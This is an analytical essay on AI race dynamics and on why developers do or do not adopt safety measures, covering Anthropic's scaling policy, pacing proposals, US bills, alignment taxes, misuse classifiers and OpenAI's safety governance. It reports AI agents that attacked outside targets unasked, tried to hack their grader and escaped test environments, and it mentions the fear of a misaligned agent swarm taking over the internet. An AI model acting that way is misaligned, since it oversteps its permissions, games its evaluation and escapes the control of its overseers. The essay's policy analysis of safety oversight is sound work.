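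The cancellation holds only if the danger stays the same when one firm drops out. Suppose that dropping out reduced the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 20%, perhaps because the other firms slowed down in response. If a catastrophe cost each firm $500 billion, dropping out would have an expected cost of $100 billion, and racing would still be better. If it cost each firm $1 trillion, the expected cost would be $200 billion for dropping out and $250 billion for racing, so the firm would drop out. The models therefore differ mainly in whether one developer's restraint makes the world safer. Tan also assumes that the runner-up gets almost nothing, which makes restraint very expensive, whereas the runner-up in Fudenberg and Koh's model keeps earning profits.

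Events in 2026 fit Tan's view of warning shots rather badly. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the system that graded their performance. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave this incident as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI responded favourably within days. This is weak evidence, because endorsing a slowdown is much easier than slowing down, but it suggests that a scare at one developer can change what its rivals are willing to discuss.

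Tan's two remedies are useful whichever model is right. One is liability for unsafe deployment, which in the two-competitor model must reach twice the cost of the catastrophe to eliminate the suicide region. The other is sharing the prize, for example through an agreement that the winner will give away part of its profits, which would make coming second less disastrous. Tan argues that liability can deter developers from risking an existential catastrophe, even though nobody would be left to collect, because a developer cannot tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable.

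### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the closest thing to a real test of whether one company's commitment can change a race between developers. The first version, from September 2023, required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place if a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic called the tiers of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to pause if it could not meet the required level in time.

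Anthropic hoped that the policy would make safeguards a condition for its own launches. It also hoped that other developers would copy the policy, in what it called a race to the top, and that governments might turn it into law. It hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act, and that the world would be ready to coordinate by the time the required safeguards became too demanding for one company.

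In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a third version of the policy and its own assessment of the first two and a half years. It reported that the policy had worked internally. The company had developed increasingly accurate classifiers (filters on a model's inputs and outputs) against chemical and biological misuse to meet the ASL-3 standard, which it had put into effect in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on the same ideas.

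Two of Anthropic's hopes had failed. The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that a stronger model is released before they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same. Meanwhile, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

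Anthropic divided its policy into what it would do regardless of others and what it thought the whole industry should do. It dropped the commitment to pause. It also turned protecting model weights against theft by states, which the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4, into a recommendation for the industry. In return, it promised a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months.

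Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, stress that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about the future. They also note that the earlier promise to pause was less firm than it looked. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version extended this to any case where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

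Williams and Freund see several reasons for concern. Without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. An actual pause would have alarmed the public and governments in a way a Risk Report cannot. Other developers might treat the change as permission to weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return. And if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. But they also think it is better to admit a constraint than to keep a promise the company would break when it mattered. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Their first reaction was rather negative but became more positive as they studied the details.

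Anthropic's worry about other developers looks justified, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pause pledges by July. It is hard to tell whether the three companies were following Anthropic or responding to the same pressure.

The revision also changed whether Anthropic acts before its competitors. Under the old policy, it started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it starts from a lower level and adopts stronger safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead. Both policies are conditional, but the order matters because if every developer waits for the others, none will strengthen its safeguards, even if all are sincere about their commitments.

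Race pressure explains only part of the revision, even on Anthropic's account. The thresholds failed partly for lack of evidence. RAND also describes its highest standard, Security Level 5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. A common rule requiring that standard now would leave every developer non-compliant. Developers lack the capacity to meet it, and a government would have to supply some of that capacity.

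### Proposals to slow down together

Seven months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic asked the industry to slow down. Amodei wrote in September that pausing had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He argued that researchers can learn much from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted developers to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not want training to stop.

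The plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

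Anthropic committed to the first step, embedded evaluators, on its own. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow. This step best fits Fudenberg and Koh's model because it shortens the time in which a developer can race unseen. It also needs no agreement, since a developer can admit evaluators whether or not its rivals do. But evaluators cannot make anyone slow down, so they help only if rivals respond to their findings.

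In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors without people), and pacing of the frontier. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended similar steps to the industry.

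The second essay also defends the race to the top and describes one way it works. Amodei asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell this to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This is the company's own anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible. It makes R negative for some measures, since a developer that skips them loses staff to rivals that do not. It would do much less for a measure that causes months of delay, because few recruits would justify such a delay.

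OpenAI's proposals came later in November. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked developers to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become and to have safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

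Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This objection is serious because a common rule lowers R only for what it measures. If developers can make their models more capable without changing the measured number, they will compete that way instead. A weak measure may still be better than none in the short run, particularly if evaluators inside the companies can see when a developer is getting around it.

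### From voluntary promises to law

A voluntary agreement can start immediately, and its members can adjust it as they learn, but it binds only those who join, and they can leave when it becomes a burden. A mandate also binds developers that would never have joined. This is its main advantage against race pressure, because the least careful competitor may determine how fast everyone else moves.

Existing mandates deal mostly with disclosure. Anthropic describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice as requiring frontier developers to create and publish safety frameworks. The Code spells out the relevant duties under the EU's AI Act. Williams and Freund add that SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and that the Code calls for Safety and Security Reports much like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

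Rules that require developers to publish a safety framework suit a company that promised one and never published it. Publishing takes little effort, and once every competitor has to do it, nobody gains by staying silent. The rules help much less with a developer that publishes a framework and then decides to take the risk. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, and those duties did not stop it from dropping its commitment to pause. Disclosure can still help indirectly by showing rivals and governments what a developer is doing, but the reports mostly rely on the developer's own account, which is much weaker evidence than an independent evaluator could gather on site.

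As of early December 2026, the US Congress had three major proposals that would go further, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. The publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
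- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before it releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways that nobody intended. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act best fits the race models. Its evaluators would shorten the time a developer can race undetected, its liability rule resembles one of Tan's remedies, and its limits on growth would apply to every developer at once. Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would stop a developer from gaining customers by skipping tests, but the developer could still race internally by using unreleased models to build better ones.

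The drawback of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would not start until 18 months after Congress passed it. In September, Amodei feared that a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If that fear is even roughly right, voluntary steps have to cover the period before any law takes effect.

### Antitrust, foreign rivals and incumbents

Competition law subjects agreements between rivals to close scrutiny, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks much like an agreement to restrict output. Within days of Amodei's first essay, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers.

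Amodei had conceded that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Altman said OpenAI could start on safety without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and suggest how to structure safety talks in the meantime.

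The antitrust objection is strongest against a private agreement on the speed of progress. It is weaker against a measure that each developer adopts by itself, such as embedded evaluators, and weakest against a statute, because obeying the same law is not a conspiracy. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also sign no agreement and only watch and respond to each other, but a court might view executives who publicly announce their conditions to each other differently. Antitrust law is therefore a reason to prefer a mandate to an industry pact, and to start with verification while the mandate is pending.

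A rule that binds only American developers does not restrain their foreign competitors. The White House does not want to lose the country's lead over China, and Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes keeping export controls, which help preserve the lead, and seeking international agreements, starting with the easiest. The easiest on ABC News's list would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent, and argues that slowing from extremely fast to only somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage.

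That argument works best while the lead is long. A domestic rule fully protects developers from losing ground to domestic rivals, but every month of delay shortens the lead over everyone the rule does not bind. Developers could still use some of that lead for testing without falling behind. How much they could safely use depends on how well each country can observe the other's progress, and observing that progress is harder than placing evaluators in a willing company. In the autumn, the United States took steps with China towards a hotline for reporting incidents, a modest form of the transparency that is needed, according to the models.

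Critics also suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unrestrained race for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself, especially at a pace set by the leader. The economic models make this concern harder to dismiss, because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a market with fewer firms can be safer. A rule that drives out small competitors might therefore both reduce the danger and enrich the survivors.

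A developer under race pressure has a selfish reason to want a rule that also protects everyone else, so it is more useful to examine the rule's design than the developer's motive. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing outcome, the leader slows down while the follower runs at full speed until it catches up. A cap on how capable any model may be would work roughly like this, because it binds the leader first. A cap on how fast each developer may improve would keep the companies in their current order, which is much better for whoever is ahead.

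## Does making a safety measure cheaper get it used?

One research group can invent a cheaper safety measure and any developer can then adopt it alone, whereas a common rule needs the cooperation of rivals, legislators or foreign governments. Paul Christiano called making safety cheaper "reducing the alignment tax". Whether it gets developers to use a measure depends on which cost was putting them off, and on whether cost was the obstacle at all.

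### Three taxes and who feels them

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike divided the alignment tax into three parts. Leike, who led the safety team at OpenAI at the time, was thinking mainly of training methods, but the division also fits filters, tests and audits.

| Tax | What it is | Who feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned one | Customers, and so the sales team |
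| Development | Researchers' time, computing power, pay for the people who rate answers | The executive who sets the research budget |
| Time to deployment | Calendar time between having a trained model and having a sufficiently aligned one | The product manager with a launch date |

Leike mentions customers, investment and lost sales. The job titles are a guess at who would raise the objection in a meeting.

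Researchers usually measure the performance tax as a drop in test scores, which is hard to compare with a budget. Leike's alternative is to ask how much extra computing power the aligned model needs, when it answers, to get back to the unaligned model's performance. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. Suppose a model has 100 tasks and normally makes one attempt at each. If the aligned version has to try every task twice and keep the better answer, it makes 200 attempts, and the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts, but only on 10 of the tasks, it makes 90 + 40 = 130 attempts, and the tax is 30%. (Leike's essay gives 40% for this second case, because it counts all four attempts as extra when the unaligned model would have made one of them anyway.)

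Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can switch to another very easily. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses, and two competitors with fewer safeguards, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more popular. Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways. C and R overlap here in the condition for adoption.

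The performance tax can also be negative. InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions. It did somewhat worse than GPT-3 on tests of question answering and translation, though OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary training text back in. But people significantly preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The development tax was modest, at a rough guess 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, and most of it did not depend on the model's size. DeepMind and Anthropic trained their assistants in much the same way. This is about as clear a case as the field has of a safety measure spreading, but it spread because it made a better product, so a measure that only improves safety may not spread as well.

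Delay is harder to reduce permanently. OpenAI took about nine months to align GPT-3. It could later produce a fairly good model in three months because it reused code and data, but Leike expected more capable models to need new methods, and developing those would use up some of the time saved.

The taxes also matter less when the AI doesn't serve customers. Suppose a developer uses AI to do alignment research, and the computing power would cost 1% of the development budget for its next model. A 1,000% tax would make the research eleven times as expensive, but that is still only 11% of the budget. Leike would accept a performance tax on such work that would ruin a commercial product, and would worry more about delay.

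### Misuse filters

The classifiers that Anthropic built to meet its ASL-3 standard were expensive to run at first. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version increased the computing needed by 23.7%. It also made the model refuse about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 ordinary ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Both effects are performance taxes, because they make answers more expensive or less useful.

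The next version at first used a single classifier that read the user's request and the model's reply together. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this classifier was better at catching misuse but increased computation by 50%. The engineers then put a check that needs much less computation in front of it. This check, called a linear probe, is a simple calculation on numbers the model has already produced while answering. It screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the classifier.

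As a hypothetical example, if the probe adds 0.5% to the cost of every exchange and sends 2% of exchanges to a full check that adds 25%, the average extra cost is 0.5 + 0.02 × 25 = 1%, instead of 25% for running the full check every time. An oversensitive probe is also tolerable, because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

The finished system, detailed in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), adds roughly 1% to computing cost and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. The improvement is large, though the figures are not fully comparable. The earlier refusal rate was an increase measured on a small sample, while the 0.05% came from a month of real use. The 1% applies to Claude Opus 4.0, an expensive model, and the same external filter would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper one.

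For the invented developer in the first section, which values a safety measure at $30 million, such a fall could decide the matter. Suppose it spends $200 million running its model. At 23.7% the filter costs $47.4 million, and the developer declines. At 1% it costs $2 million, and the developer accepts. The decision changes at 15%, so a further fall from 1% to 0.1% would achieve nothing for this developer. (Some models of races also predict that firms will use cheaper safety to go faster.)

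Anthropic adopted the classifiers before their cost fell because its own policy already required the safeguards. Its cost figures don't show whether rivals began to use similar filters once they were cheap. The classifiers therefore show that engineers can remove most of a safety tax within about a year, but not how many developers had left safeguards unused because of that tax.

Google DeepMind aims more generally to improve the trade-off between safety and performance. Any developer can get more safety by accepting a slower or more hesitant model, as Anthropic did with the classifier that cost 50% more. Improving the trade-off, as the probe did, means getting more safety at the same performance, or the same safety at lower cost. This is a good aim for research because a better trade-off helps any developer that places some value on safety. But a developer can also use the whole improvement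 to increase performance and leave safety unchanged.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge from users by removing it from a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out text on dual-use biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons. The filtered models had little knowledge of the dangerous material, and their general abilities were unaffected. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of text). This resistance is valuable for open models, because anyone who downloads one can remove an external filter.

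Filtering training text imposes different taxes from a classifier. Building the filter and running it over the text is a development tax, but the finished model costs no more to run than an unfiltered one. The performance tax is close to zero for most customers and heavy for a few, such as a virologist whose legitimate work needs what the filter removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions a competing technique that can produce two models from one training run, one with the sensitive ability for trusted users and one without it. With filtering, a developer would have to train a second model to serve the virologist.

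Filtering has become common among developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text. The same paper calls it the safeguard of choice for these models. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

Both models came out before *Deep Ignorance*, so its findings on cost cannot explain why their developers chose filtering. Filtering probably cost them little from the start, because biological databases label sequences by organism and a developer can leave out viruses without judging millions of documents one by one. The developers also adopted it before anyone had established how well it resists tampering in models of this kind, which the 2026 paper set out to measure. A measure that costs little can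 apparently be adopted before there is much evidence that it works, which fits the condition for adoption, where even a small or uncertain e is enough when C is very small.

### Proofs that used to take years

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program has some stated property. Software engineers have known for decades that it works, but few have used it because it took so much expert labour. The usual example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or one person-year for every 435 lines of code.

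Kleppmann's *Prediction* (December 2025) argued that AI would change these economics and bring formal verification into the mainstream. Writing proofs suits language models unusually well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Ten months later, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

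The comparison with seL4 somewhat exaggerates the fall in cost, because the new proofs establish less. They show, for example, that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which is a much narrower result than proving that a kernel does everything its designers specified. The 123 libraries also don't count as 123 adoptions, because Anthropic and Theorem did the proving and the libraries' maintainers did not have to decide whether it was worth paying for.

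There are better signs of adoption elsewhere. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wrote in November that AI had made formal verification mainstream, citing a surge of start-ups, a company that verifies C programs and hardware designs, and Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal. Keles guessed that the amount of software described as formally verified might have grown a thousandfold. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) recounts how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had the model formalise one of the company's own tools and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), from the security firm Zellic, describes a proof covering a whole program compiled for x86 processors. Such processors are harder to model than the RISC-V processors in Anthropic's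 project, but far more common.

Use spread quickly after the price fell, but other things had changed too. AI had become good at finding and exploiting bugs, which made unverified software more dangerous, and it was writing a great deal of new code that somebody had to check. In the condition for adoption, C fell while p rose, and the anecdotes from 2026 can't show how much each contributed.

Now that proofs are easier to produce, a larger share of the work is choosing the right statement to prove and the right model of the computer to assume. A proof is only as good as these two choices, and people still have to get both right. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells this kind of expertise, say that this work is now the bottleneck. Keles, who is very optimistic about the technique, wants people to name the property that was verified instead of saying "formally verified software". AI developers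 can use such proofs mainly to secure the systems around a model, such as those that guard its weights. A proof that a server can't crash doesn't show how the model on it will behave.

### How the web became encrypted

Website encryption has a longer record than any of these AI measures, and better data. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, stops others on the network from reading or altering what passes between a browser and a site. To use it, a site needs a certificate from an organisation that browsers trust. The certificate is a signed file that ties an encryption key to the site's name.

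*Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate in 2015. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install one, and had to do it again every year or so. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates were correctly configured. Encryption hardly slowed a modern site down, so in Leike's terms there was almost no performance tax, but the development tax was enough to deter someone who ran a small site in their spare time.

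Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, opened to the public in December 2015 with free certificates that software could obtain, install and renew automatically. The Linux Foundation's *Let's Encrypt* reports that 39% of page loads used HTTPS at that point. Sophos' *Let's Encrypt issues one billionth free certificate* reports that the share was 58% in June 2017 and 81% in early 2020, when the service issued its billionth certificate.

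Price may not explain the whole rise, because sites also came under other pressure to encrypt over the same period. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to enter passwords or card numbers on unencrypted pages, and Chrome then extended its warnings to more situations. Google ranked encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results, and the White House required encryption on federal sites.

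Felt, Barnes and colleagues, in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, help separate these effects because their measurements stop in February 2017, just as the warnings began. Between April 2016 and that month, the share of roughly a million ranked sites that supported HTTPS rose from 30% to 40%. They attribute this growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms such as Squarespace that had started to support HTTPS. The warnings can't have caused much of it, unless site owners were preparing for them. Some of this increase of a third would probably have happened anyway, because the number of such sites with certificates had already grown by 23% between 2012 and 2013, before Let's Encrypt existed.

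Large sites had different reasons for adopting HTTPS, since $178 cannot have held them back. The share of 100 leading sites that used it by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. Felt and colleagues suggest two reasons, public demand and new browser features that worked only on encrypted pages. Adoption rose faster over a year in which the warnings were taking effect, from 37 of the top 100 sites to 71, according to Google's *Say "yes" to HTTPS*.

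Large sites get most of the traffic, so they also account for most of the rise in page loads. Let's Encrypt supplied certificates to 35% of the encrypted sites in the top million in January 2019, but only about 3.6% of new secure connections in a test version of Firefox used one. Among sites that had stayed in the top million since 2015 and now used Let's Encrypt, 75% had previously bought a certificate elsewhere, so the free certificate saved them money but didn't change whether they used encryption.

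Making certificates free was not enough, even for small sites. The company StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but most page loads were still unencrypted four years later. StartCom's customers had to install the certificates themselves. They also had to pay to cancel one, which became a problem when a serious security flaw forced many sites to cancel theirs. Let's Encrypt removed both the fees and the installation work. Around 200 hosting companies built it into their services. One plug-in for cPanel, a popular control panel, obtained the certificates for about half of the domains Let's Encrypt covered, and many of those site owners probably never made a decision about encryption.

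The AI developers most like small websites are small companies that build on open models and have to add their own filters. Free filters might help them a little, and filters that the hosting company switches on by default would probably help much more. A frontier developer is more like a top-100 site, which could always afford an HTTPS certificate and switched to HTTPS when users and browsers gave it a reason to.

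HTTPS adoption has levelled off, at 95 to 99% of Chrome's page visits since 2020, according to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*. Google responded by putting more pressure on the remaining sites. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users for permission before first opening any public site without encryption. Certificates have been free for a decade, so the sites that still lack one presumably have some reason other than price.

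### Measures that cost almost nothing

Some AI safety measures are already cheap, yet many developers don't use them. A developer that has tested its model already has the results, and writing them up for publication takes a few people a few days, which is trivial next to the cost of training the model. Yet xAI published no model card with Grok 4, and six companies failed to publish a safety framework as promised. Appointing an executive risk officer costs one salary, but most frontier developers don't describe having one. Researchers can't get these measures adopted by making them cheaper, because there is hardly any cost left to remove.

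A useful test is whether the developer would use the measure if somebody else paid for all of it, including staff time and compensation for any loss of performance. If so, cost was the obstacle. Otherwise the cause lies elsewhere, and money spent on developing cheaper methods will be wasted.

The test needs some care with safety reports, because the expense of writing a report may not be why it is missing. The developer may never have run the safety tests, in which case the larger expense is testing. Or it may have run them and disliked the results, and publishing them could bring lawsuits, bad press or awkward questions from customers. A better template or an AI system that drafts the text would not reduce those risks, because they come from what the report would reveal, but a rule that made every competitor publish might reduce them.

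Delay is a better excuse than expense for not publishing a report, but it doesn't explain why a report never appears. A report that must be ready on launch day can hold up the launch, and a product manager may mind a week's wait more than any expense. But the developer could publish the report a few weeks after launch and lose almost nothing.

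## What gives a safety team the power to get its measures used?

Some safety measures go unused even though people inside the company have asked for them. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the newest models were being tested without proper monitoring. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries New York Times reporting, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to keep the release on schedule. The employees said the company added no security protocols. Months after the warning, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked outside targets, breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

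Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) found that some staff had raised security concerns even earlier, before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. These accounts can't show how often the executives were right to say no, because any large company receives many warnings and reporters naturally look for the ones that came true.

### Whose estimate decides

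In cases like this, people inside the company want a measure, but other people decide on releases, budgets and computing power. The people who decide can reject the measure or deny the safety team the staff and chips it needs. In the condition for adoption, A is 0 when nobody with authority decides for the measure. OpenAI's executives had authority, but they weighed monitoring differently from the employees who wanted more of it.

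The invented developer from the first section shows how much it can matter who decides. Its executives count only 30% of the damage from an accident as the company's own, so to them the measure is worth $30 million. A safety team that counts all the damage values it at $100 million. If the measure costs $60 million, including $50 million in business lost to rivals, the team would adopt it and the executives would not. Giving the team the decision would therefore get the measure adopted without any new information or reduction in cost. If the measure cost $120 million, the team would decline it too, so governance reform would not change the outcome.

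The company in this example still loses $50 million to its rivals, so its executives and investors have an ongoing reason to take the decision back from the safety team. They may also be right to do so, because executives can see costs that a safety team can't, and a team that is blamed for accidents but not for delays will tend to ask for too much caution.

### A fifth of the computing power

The best-documented case of a company depriving a safety team of resources began in July 2023, when OpenAI created its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

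Less than a year later both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, who said it never got close to 20%. It received much less through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between reviews. One source said this held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to the allegations. A later New Yorker investigation, which Tech Brew summarises, put the team's share at 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

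The promise was loose enough to make a breach hard to prove. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year. On that last reading, even the New Yorker's figure was on schedule. OpenAI had also pledged the compute to aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, so the executives could have counted other teams' work toward the pledge. The pledge covered only the compute secured by July 2023. If the team had received 5% of that amount each year while the company's total compute doubled annually, the team's share of the total would have been about 0.6% in the fourth year.

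The Superalignment team's story shows how a team without authority loses resources. It differs from the emails about monitoring, which show a developer refusing a known measure, because the team was looking for new safety methods. Kahn's sources said only Sutskever had the influence to win arguments over compute. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with the board to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said the compute shortage then got worse, while another said it had existed from the start. Either way, the team depended on bargaining with executives, and nobody outside management could enforce the promise.

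### What each remedy changes

Six reforms could give a safety team more power. Each of them leaves executives some way around it.

| Remedy | What it changes | What executives can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to delay a release | The model waits until the team or a committee agrees | Withhold information, or use the model internally |
| Reporting line to the board | Directors hear bad news from the people who found it | Persuade the directors, who rely on them for most other information |
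| Protected budget | Staff and chips no longer depend on quarterly bargaining | Define the budget so loosely that almost anything satisfies it |
| Internal audit | Separate staff check whether promised measures are working | Ignore the findings, if the board doesn't follow up |
| Outside audit | People whose careers lie elsewhere do the checking | Choose the auditor and limit its access |
| Protection for staff who report problems | A warning no longer costs an employee a job or shares | Carry on, if nobody who hears the warning can stop them |

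Only the authority to delay a release directly changes who decides. The other five supply the information and resources that make this authority useful. A committee that can halt a release has little real power if it never hears about a failed test. The same is true of an auditor who finds the failure but can only write it down.

A protected budget needs a number that somebody can check. OpenAI could have promised its safety team a set amount of chip time per quarter, named the people allowed to reduce it, and had the team report to the board on what it received. Headcount is a cruder guide to a team's power. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. This is a columnist's rough estimate, and a small team may still get everything it asks for, but such a small number suggests that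 safety staff have little influence when they compete for resources.

Protection for staff matters because a company can use money to keep them quiet. Kahn reports that departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that clause. If they refused to sign or broke the agreement, the company could take back their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. But even an unenforced threat can keep people quiet, and Kahn's sources gave fear of losing equity as one reason for staying anonymous.

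California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the act. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly. The act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so other engineers who discover a problem may have to rely on general whistleblower law, which mostly covers reports of illegal conduct.

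The two employees who wrote to OpenAI's executives had already told somebody senior. The requirement to inform directors might have helped them, although a quarterly report could easily arrive after the release.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has a four-person Safety and Security Committee that can overrule its executives on safety and halt releases. Its leader is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2025) quotes Kolter as saying that the committee's remit extends well beyond existential risks to the whole range of safety and security issues, which would include a chatbot that damages its users' mental health.

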